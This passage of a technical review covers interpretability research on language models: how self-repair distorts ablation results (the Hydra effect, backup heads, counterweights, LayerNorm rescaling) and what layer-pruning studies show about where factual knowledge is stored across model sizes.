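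Brzezinka did not remove any heads, so the widespread signal could still have a very localised cause. A few heads could recognise the name and pass the result on to many others, which would then respond to it. Recognition is also different from recall. Bielik 1.5B's internal activity separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but the model did not give fully correct answers about any of the 42 famous ones. Bielik 11B gave fully correct answers about 19 of them, with no clear improvement in the internal signal.

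Attribution graphs show both steps in more detail by tracing one answer back through features, which are learned combinations of neurons, instead of through whole heads or MLP blocks. The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Brzezinka cites it for "known answer" features, which can cause the model to make up facts when they activate at the wrong time. This suggests that the mechanism for deciding to answer is separate from the facts. If so, an ablation that stops a model from answering may have removed its recognition of the subject and left the fact in place.

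Venkatesh cites the same work for the claim that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. Graphs of a single production model can't establish this for factual recall. Testing it would require tracing the same facts in several sizes of one model family. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits built from features are no better than the other circuits at combining specificity to a task with consistency across its examples.

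## Self-repair: how redundancy distorts ablation results

Ablation studies assume that the damage from removing a component shows how much that component contributed. This assumption often fails in language models because later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. If the strength of self-repair varies with model size, ablation could show a false trend in localisation or hide a real one.

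### Direct and total effects

A component can help the model reach the right answer in two ways. It can raise the answer's logit itself, or it can supply information that later components use. The direct effect covers only the first way. It is the amount that the component's own output adds to the answer's logit while every other output stays fixed. The total effect is the amount by which the logit falls when a researcher ablates the component and lets the rest of the model respond. Self-repair is the gap between them:

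$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle". When a researcher ablates it, later components restore 1.4. The logit falls by only 0.6, so ablation measures less than a third of the head's contribution.

Suppose that a smaller model also has a head that adds 2.0, but its later components restore only 0.4. The measured effect of ablating it is then 1.6. The larger model's head looks less than half as important, so a researcher might conclude that the larger model distributes recall more widely, even though the two heads contribute the same amount. If the larger model had the weaker repair, its head would look more important instead.

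The gap can also be negative. Ablating an early component can cause a large drop even if the component adds almost nothing to the logit directly, because later components depend on it. A single ablation can cause both repair and this damage, and the measurement gives only their net effect.

### Repair during factual recall

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They ablated the attention output and the MLP output of each layer in turn at the final token, replacing them with the same layer's outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's leading answer.

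McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. Without compensation elsewhere in the model, it should be at least as large, because removing a layer destroys its direct contribution and may also harm later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to raise the answer's logit more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

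In the intact model, many late MLP blocks lower the logit of the leading answer, which the paper calls erasure. They lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, stronger attention and weaker erasure together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The paper does not give separate percentages for the two effects, but attention accounts for more of the response to ablations in earlier layers, while the MLP blocks account for almost all of the response to ablating layer 23.

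Layer 23 also showed the most regular repair, with the direct effect on a prompt predicting 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation. This repair therefore came mostly from reduced erasure rather than from another attention layer taking over. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so practice at coping with missing parts cannot explain the repair.

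### Single heads and ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change and might cause an unusual response, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads instead. They used ordinary text and tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family and at every size they tested, the rest of the model compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, but usually only in part.

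Self-repair was also noisy. Ablating the same head could trigger almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the correct answer's logit rose. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit fell after ablation.

Some of the repair happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head with no components after it, the change in the answer's logit is

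$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S$ is 2 per cent larger than $S'$, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution. The error is smaller for a logit difference. If the right answer leads a wrong one by 2, the same rescaling adds only 0.04 to the gap.

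Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, rescaling offsets an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They calculated this average after limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent, and they regard it as only a rough indication.

They also traced erasure to small sets of neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.3, an effect they call anti-erasure. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block offset at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. Different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

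### Backups and counterweights

A head can have a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6 for two different reasons. One is that a backup component adds 1.4 to the logit only when the head is ablated, so the logit falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The other is that a counterweight subtracts 1.4 only while the head is working, so ablation lowers the logit from 0.6 to 0. The drop is 0.6 in both cases, but only the backup makes the model redundant. With a counterweight, the model has a single route to the answer, and the total effect correctly measures the head's net contribution while the direct effect overstates it.

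The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must choose between John and Mary. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the prompt. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes only their role in this task.

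Backups of this kind duplicate recall but not necessarily storage. The name movers and their backups copy the same name from the same prompt. Similarly, several heads might each be able to copy "Seattle" from the subject's vector even if the model stores the fact only once.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from counterweights which are active all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing these neurons, the researchers weakened and then reversed their signal in steps. A backup that switches on after a loss should stay at its normal level until the signal has fallen far enough. Most of the later units instead changed in proportion to the signal:

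$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the unit's contribution to the right verdict. The strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights.

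The researchers chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions do not describe the models as a whole. The definition is also broad, because a unit that always supports the right answer still has a negative slope if it supports that answer more when the main signal weakens. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do this as a group, so a negative slope does not rule out redundancy. Judging a statement that already contains the answer may also use different components from recalling the answer.

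Components often oppose each other even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in the first two thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the next layer's correction, which could look like repair. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern, so ablation results could differ between families for reasons unrelated to size.

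### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The amount of apparent repair also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, an input the rest of the model may never have received in training. It also tends to shorten the residual stream more than other ablations do. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the scaling factor fell on every token under zero ablation, on 99 per cent of tokens under mean ablation and on 91 per cent under resample ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer.

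Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many prompts. This preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as a general push towards city names, and removes what is specific to one subject. But the average may not resemble any output the component produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output from a different prompt. That output is realistic by itself, though not in its new context, and it can bring in information about the other prompt's subject. The results vary a lot with the choice of prompt, so researchers average over several.

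Ahmad and colleagues point out that none of these methods reliably removes a signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so that 4 is neutral. Setting the neuron to zero gives the model an exaggerated signal for "false". This more than reverses the evidence when the statement is true, but strengthens the correct answer when it is false. The mean over a balanced set of statements would be neutral here, and resampling would give 2 or 6 depending on the prompt sampled. Two models could therefore seem to differ in self-repair only because zero is further from normal activity in one of them.

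### Whether repair changes with model size

Rushing and Nanda do not report what share of the direct effect is repaired at each model size. This ratio becomes extreme when the direct effect is close to zero, and heads within a layer differ widely. Their results show that repair occurs in both small and large models, but not whether it grows or shrinks with model size.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, make a direct comparison, though on the John and Mary task rather than on stored facts. In six Pythia models, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how much of this loss the rest of the model restored. Part of the repair came from copy-suppression heads. These heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to repeat, and they lower it less when the signal for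 that name weakens.

The table gives each source of repair as a percentage of the lost contribution. A total above 100 per cent means that the right name's lead grew after the damage.

| Model | Total repair | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLP blocks and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 108% | 73% | 21% | 14% |
| Pythia-1B | 128% | −6% | 139% | −5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 104% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
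| Pythia-2.8B | 46% | 19% | 10% | 17% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Pythia-12B | 32% | 9% | 8% | 14% |

Repair is complete in the three smallest models but covers only about a third of the loss in the two largest. Most of this decline in repair occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A second experiment damaged the heads by storing their weights at low precision instead of ablating them. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 per cent in Pythia-410M to 91 per cent in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion.

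Larger models still have heads that compensate for ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that 9 heads supplied 90 per cent of the positive response to the ablation in Pythia-410M and 34 did in Pythia-12B, which is about the same share of all heads (2.3 and 2.4 per cent). The number did not rise steadily with model size, because a single head was enough in Pythia-1B. Holding the 34 heads in Pythia-12B at their original outputs caused a further loss of 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. This may be because some heads helped while others made things worse, but the experiment did not test this.

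These results may not carry over to facts. Copy suppression, which supplied most of the repair in Pythia-410M, acts on words already in the prompt, and the answer to a factual prompt usually isn't there. The Chinchilla model restored about 70 per cent of its losses on factual prompts, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size. The two experiments used different tasks and removed different components, so the gap could have several causes. Training also affects repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one name-mover head grew as a model was trained further on the task.

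None of these studies measured the repair of factual recall across several sizes of one model family. If this repair also weakens as models get larger, ablating one component at a time will make components in large models look more important than equally strong components in small ones.

### What repair does to each measure

Uneven repair can make effects look more or less concentrated than they are. If a model instead repairs the same fraction of every component's effect, their relative sizes stay the same, and so does the measure of concentration. In the invented example below, one strong head has a direct effect of 4.0 and four weak heads have 0.5 each. $K_{80}$ is the smallest number of heads that together account for 80 per cent of the measured effect.

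| | Measured effect of the strong head | Measured effect of each weak head | $K_{80}$ | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 70% repair for every head | 1.2 | 0.15 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 90% repair for the strong head only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 90% repair for the weak heads only | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.1 |

When only the strong head has a backup, it drops to the bottom of the ranking and the effect appears to be spread almost evenly over five heads. When only the weak heads have backups, the strong head seems to account for nearly all of the effect. In real models, repair varies between heads, layers and prompts.

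Even uniform repair affects measures that depend on the absolute size of the damage. In this example, five heads each lower the logit by at least 0.5 when removed if there is no repair, but only one does if repair is 70 per cent. The comparison of a French neuron in Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B has the same weakness, because part of the 40-fold fall in the neuron's effect could come from a change in repair. Strong repair also raises the counts from cumulative ablation, because they include the backups.

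Causal tracing is less likely than ablation to miss backup components, because it tests whether restoring a component is enough to recover the model's answer. It can still miss components that work only in combination, and components that counteract others can reduce the measured effect by responding to the restored signal. Sparse probing leaves the model's activity unchanged, so self-repair cannot affect its scores.

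Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked every attention head by both ablation and restoration to test how far the two methods agree. In one version of the task with John and Mary, the rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. For choosing a war's end date, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The two methods agreed much more when the original and corrupted prompts were very similar, for example when the two names swapped places. These results suggest that conclusions about larger models can depend more on the choice of method, although the evidence for a size effect comes from only two tasks.

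### Corrections for repair

The simplest correction is to measure direct effects and leave the model intact, so that later components have no damage to compensate for. But direct effects miss every component that works through others. For example, the early MLP blocks that enrich the subject's vector have no direct effect on the answer, because they write at a different token position from the one where the model predicts it. Direct effects can be informative about the last step of recall, though they still count contributions that later layers erase.

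Ablating sets of components reveals backups that single ablations miss, but the number of possible sets makes them hard to search. A model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure each remaining head's ablation effect twice, once with the known set intact and once with it ablated, and look for heads whose effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best score computed from the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. But the method needs a good starting set. Starting from other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

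Ablating more heads does not always do more damage either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the right name's lead by less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Some of the other heads must work against the right answer once the circuit is removed, and ablating all 144 removes those heads too.

A related way to check for backups is to delete the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact backup. This search could miss a backup spread thinly over many components.

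During an ablation, researchers can also freeze some later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. Freezing the normalisation scaling factors removes the effect of rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze these factors, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth and became easier to tell apart from other heads, so rescaling had not created the backups.

Freezing heads can show whether their response to an ablation protects the answer, but it also changes what the experiment measures. A frozen head keeps passing on information it received from the ablated component, so some of that component's influence survives. Freezing also mixes intact and damaged activity in a way that might not occur on any prompt. In the three largest Pythia models, when Gupta and colleagues froze both the backup heads and the copy-suppression heads, the correct name's lead fell by more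 than the ablated heads had contributed directly. In Pythia-2.8B, it fell by 1.77 logits, twice the 0.89 that the ablation had removed.

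## Deleting whole layers and measuring what knowledge survives

Ablating one head or neuron often does little damage, partly because later components compensate. Layer pruning is a much larger intervention, in which engineers delete whole layers, sometimes dozens, to make a model cheaper to run, and then test what it can still do. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used pruning to study how models store knowledge. They reasoned that if a model answers questions equally well without a layer, it does not need that layer's weights to store the relevant knowledge.

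Some of the researchers' models lost about half of their layers, mostly deep ones, before scores collapsed. The researchers inferred that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge. That inference depends on what the questions measure and on why the models could do without the deleted layers.

### Choosing the layers to delete

If a block of layers barely changes the direction of the vectors in the residual stream, the layer after the block should cope without it, because its input stays nearly the same. To find such blocks, Gromov and colleagues measured the angular distance between the input to layer $\ell$ and the input to the layer $n$ places later:

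$$d\left(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}\right) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $x_T$ is the vector at the last token of a text. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. They averaged it over 10,000 web texts and, for each $n$, chose the starting layer with the smallest average:

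$$\ell^*(n) = \arg\min_\ell\, d\left(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}\right)$$

To remove eight layers from a 32-layer model, for example, the researchers would compare all 25 possible blocks of eight consecutive layers. They deleted the block that changed the vectors least and connected the layers on either side of the gap. The chosen blocks were usually deep in the model but excluded the last layer, which changes the vectors a great deal.

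A block with a small angular distance may still contribute to factual recall. The information that the Space Needle is in Seattle may be a small part of a long vector, so a layer could add it without turning the vector much. The measurement also covers only the last token of each text, whereas an important site in causal tracing is the last token of the subject.

After deleting layers, Gromov and colleagues trained each model briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to the MLP blocks.

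### How much of each model could go

The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, accuracy stayed almost level and then dropped suddenly to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The table shows roughly where the drop occurred. The researchers reported one figure or range for each model family, and the layer counts are calculated from it.

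| Model | Layers | Share deleted at the collapse | Layers deleted | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 | 14–18 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2 70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 | 36–44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 | 21 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 25% | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 20% | 6 | 26 |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |

These figures offer little support for Gromov and colleagues' view that larger and deeper models withstand pruning better, for which they give Llama-2 13B and 70B as examples. The three Llama-2 models differ tenfold in size, but the paper gives the same range for all of them, and elsewhere it says accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter model drops when 40 to 50 per cent of layers are removed. The three models with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers differ far more, from 20 per cent for Qwen to about 50 per cent for Llama-2.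 Model family therefore seems to matter more than size.

Across the Llama-2 models, about half the layers are needed to keep the MMLU score, or about 16 in the smallest model and 40 in the largest. If MMLU measured stored knowledge, that knowledge would be spread over more layers in the larger model, but over a similar share of the total.

Qwen3-1.7B, a newer small model, tolerated less deletion. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that deleting seven of its 28 layers lowered its average on five multiple-choice tests from 60 per cent to between 44 and 46 per cent across three pruning methods, even after repair. Guessing would score 35 per cent. The five tests do not include MMLU, so the result does not fit directly into the table.

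The pruning criterion also affects which layers look dispensable. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that pruning to preserve a model's ability to predict ordinary text removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while pruning to preserve performance on particular tasks removed more scattered layers. According to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), similar layers are close together in some model families and spread across the whole depth in others.

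The layers also depend on one another. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which layers 27 and 10 were the two least important when deleted one at a time, but deleting layers 10 and 11 together did slightly less damage than deleting 27 and 10. Ranking layers individually therefore doesn't reliably predict how many a model can lose.

### Choosing a letter without recalling the answer

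To answer an MMLU question, a model has to recognise the right option and then produce its letter. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, separated these two abilities in Llama-3.1-8B. They deleted layers from the end of the model and measured its performance on MMLU and on six tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, which score the full text of each option instead of a letter. Performance on the six tests fell steadily while MMLU accuracy stayed level. MMLU accuracy then collapsed when they removed one more layer.

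The smallest model that still did well on MMLU consisted of the first 18 of the 32 layers. Bick and colleagues kept only one attention head in each of its last two layers, and the model still scored 66 per cent. Switching off either of these heads lowered the MMLU score to about 25 per cent but left the average on the other six tests at 39 per cent. That average was already low, since guessing would score about 33 per cent if it is a plain average of accuracies.

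This may explain the sudden collapse in other models. The deletion could have removed a mechanism for matching an answer to its letter, like the one Lieberum and colleagues described in Chinchilla, while knowledge disappeared gradually. The point of collapse would then show where that mechanism is, not where the facts are stored. Gromov and colleagues' data fit this view in one respect, since the loss on ordinary text after healing rose slowly and smoothly as more layers were deleted, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

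The scoring method can also change which layers seem important, even with the same questions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed individual layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the given options, only removing the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops.

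### Free recall after deletion

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly compared multiple-choice and generated answers. They removed either eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without further training to repair the damage. Their tests included NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that a model normally answers from memory, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

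| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| NQ-Open | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

Without the MLP blocks, the model kept 95 per cent of its MMLU score but only 7 per cent of its score for free recall. He and colleagues explain the difference by how each test uses the model's output. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the next token before and after pruning, $\Delta z$ the changes in the logits, and $T$ the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For small changes, the divergence between the two distributions is approximately

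$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The variance gives more weight to likely tokens, so disturbances among the leading candidates matter most. In free generation, each token of the answer has to outscore all the other candidates, and one wrong token changes the context for every token that follows. A multiple-choice test compares only a few option tokens. In He and colleagues' examples, these option tokens were mostly not among the leading candidates, and their order tended to stay the same.

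The collapse on NQ-Open would be expected if MLP blocks store facts, but it is weak evidence that they do. Removing the MLP blocks deleted 20 per cent of the parameters, compared with 4 per cent for the attention blocks, and also reduced the mathematics score to zero. When He and colleagues removed eight MLP blocks from Qwen2.5-7B, the model produced incoherent, repetitive text. A model in that condition can't output a fact even if its remaining weights still encode it.

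A gentler method is to delete one layer at a time. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) did this to versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B and tested them on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Zeroing the most important layer lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 per cent, so no single layer was necessary for most of the answers. On mathematics, accuracy fell by 60 to 80 per cent.

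This does not show that each fact is distributed. Suppose every fact depends on one layer, and the facts are spread evenly over 32 layers. Deleting any layer would then destroy only about 3 per cent of them, even though each fact is as localised by layer as possible. Average accuracy can't distinguish this model from one in which every fact has a backup. To tell them apart, one would need to record which questions the model gets wrong after each deletion, and whether it gets any of them wrong after several different deletions.

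Song and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on science questions with and without supporting text. Supporting text made the model more robust to the loss of almost any layer, especially the middle and deep layers. This suggests that those layers help the model answer from memory, which is in tension with the paper's conclusion that knowledge is concentrated in shallow layers.

### Lost facts and demoted answers

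A pruned model may still rank the right answer highly without giving it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero and tested the model in nine languages. Of the questions the model had previously answered correctly both as multiple choice and by generating the answer, there were about 28 per cent for which it still chose the right option but no longer generated the answer. For these questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model's output.

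Before pruning, the model's most likely answer was correct for 46.9 per cent of questions, compared with 37.8 per cent afterwards. But the share of questions for which at least one of ten randomly sampled answers was correct hardly changed, falling from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. Pruning therefore mostly damaged the model's ranking of answers.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the smaller models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as free answering did. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, multiple-choice accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent, while free answering still got worse. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that larger models may store the relevant signals more redundantly. Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, showed the same pattern as the larger Qwen models.

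The experiment is also only indirect evidence about stored facts, because every prompt included a passage containing the answer. The ability that survived may have been reading rather than recall. Wen and colleagues removed individual weights throughout the model rather than whole layers, which may affect redundancy differently.

### Whether healing restores facts or reteaches them

Healing makes it harder to infer where facts were stored, because a fact could be lost with a deleted layer and relearned in the new training. Gromov and colleagues argue against this possibility by comparing two pruning strategies on Llama-2 70B. The first removed the block of layers with the smallest angular distance, and the second removed the deepest layers except the last. The second did much worse before healing, but the two performed about equally well afterwards. They take this as strong evidence that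 healing repairs the connection between the remaining layers and does not add knowledge.

Both models could also have scored equally after healing because they relearned the same things, so the comparison is not decisive by itself. Other details make large-scale relearning unlikely. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly, so most of the surviving performance was there before healing. The matrices added to Llama-2 7B had fewer than 3 million adjustable parameters, under 0.05 per cent of the model's total. A rare fact would seldom appear in 164 million tokens of general web text, and the small models trained by Allen-Zhu and Li needed many exposures to store facts efficiently.

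An experiment with invented facts would show whether a model kept its knowledge after losing layers or relearned it during healing, the further training that repairs the damage. Researchers could teach a model fictional biographies, delete layers, and heal it on text that does not mention those people. Any biographies the model could still recall must have survived in its remaining weights.

### Skipping and swapping layers

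The finding that networks can tolerate losing a layer predates pruning studies of large language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the first layer of a transformer was crucial, but that deleting any other layer barely affected its predictions. Earlier work had found the same pattern in image-recognition networks with residual connections.

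Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion. They deleted each layer in turn and, in separate tests, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without retraining the models afterwards. The models generally retained 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, though deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so neighbouring layers do not have to run in a strict order.

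Models with more layers were more robust. But one layer is 8.3 per cent of GPT-2 small's layers and only 2.1 per cent of GPT-2 XL's, so deleting one is a smaller intervention in the larger model. Comparing redundancy requires deleting equal shares, such as one layer from GPT-2 small and four from GPT-2 XL.

GPT-2 was also more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which is an effect of total size. GPT-2 has fewer parameters per layer, and its training used dropout, which probably encourages redundancy.

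### What the deep layers contribute

Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter for reasoning, even if they are unnecessary for multiple-choice knowledge. They tested Llama-2 70B on mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation of a text. Both scores fell as soon as the researchers removed any layers. MMLU accuracy did not fall immediately, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so producing a long answer was not in itself the problem.

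*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that deleting even one layer could sharply lower scores in mathematics and programming, while summarisation scores stayed largely stable. But Song and colleagues found that removing single middle or late layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B had almost no effect on HellaSwag scores. The results may differ because one layer was removed instead of many, or because of the choice of model.

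Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, conclude instead that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. They skipped layers on ten mathematics problems and measured how the rest of the model responded. Layers in the second half mattered for predicting the current token, but skipping them at earlier tokens had very little effect on later predictions.

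If the second half of the network contributes almost nothing to later tokens, the model must enrich the subject's vector mostly in the first half. The result is more direct evidence than the pruning scores that recall happens early in the network, although it comes from mathematics problems. The model could still store facts in deep layers and use them only at the final token.

Refinement and reasoning can be compatible explanations, because one wrong token can ruin a long calculation, which may therefore depend on precise probabilities at every step. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use deeper layers for harder problems or for questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the country it is in.

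### Whether extra depth does new work

A deeper model could use its additional layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more layers. To find out, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were best when the two layers were at the same relative depth, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one.

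Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model stretches out the same kind of computation the small model does. Recalling a fact would then take the same share of each model's depth, such as seven layers in the small model and about twelve in the large one. If the larger model had instead kept the small model's computation and added new steps at the end, its early layers should have matched the small model's one for one, and its last layers should have been hard to predict. However, the maps compare whole vectors and could miss a change in how the model handles individual facts.

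Liu and colleagues, whose causal traces also suggested groups of layers that widen with depth, tried to express the benefit of extra layers as a law. They split a model's loss into parts that depend on its width $m$, its number of layers $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$L - L_0 = A\,m^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,D^{-c}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants. They fitted the equation to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models and obtained a depth exponent $b$ of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. Both values are consistent with 1, which would mean that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

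The change made by each layer also shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, a typical middle layer turned the residual vector by about 0.45 radians. The relation predicts about half that angle for a model with 48 layers.

Liu and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that layers build successively more abstract features, but then deeper models should add new steps instead of making each step smaller. The second is that layers follow a smooth path in small steps. However, in simple networks trained to do this, the exponent approached 3, well above the value for language models, and successive updates in the language models were not aligned as a smooth path would require.

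The third explanation is that similar layers average out one another's errors. Suppose that each of $\ell$ layers makes an independent error of size $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{\ell} \times \frac{1}{\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives the $1/\ell$ in the fitted law. The simple networks trained on a process with unrelated steps produced the same exponent.

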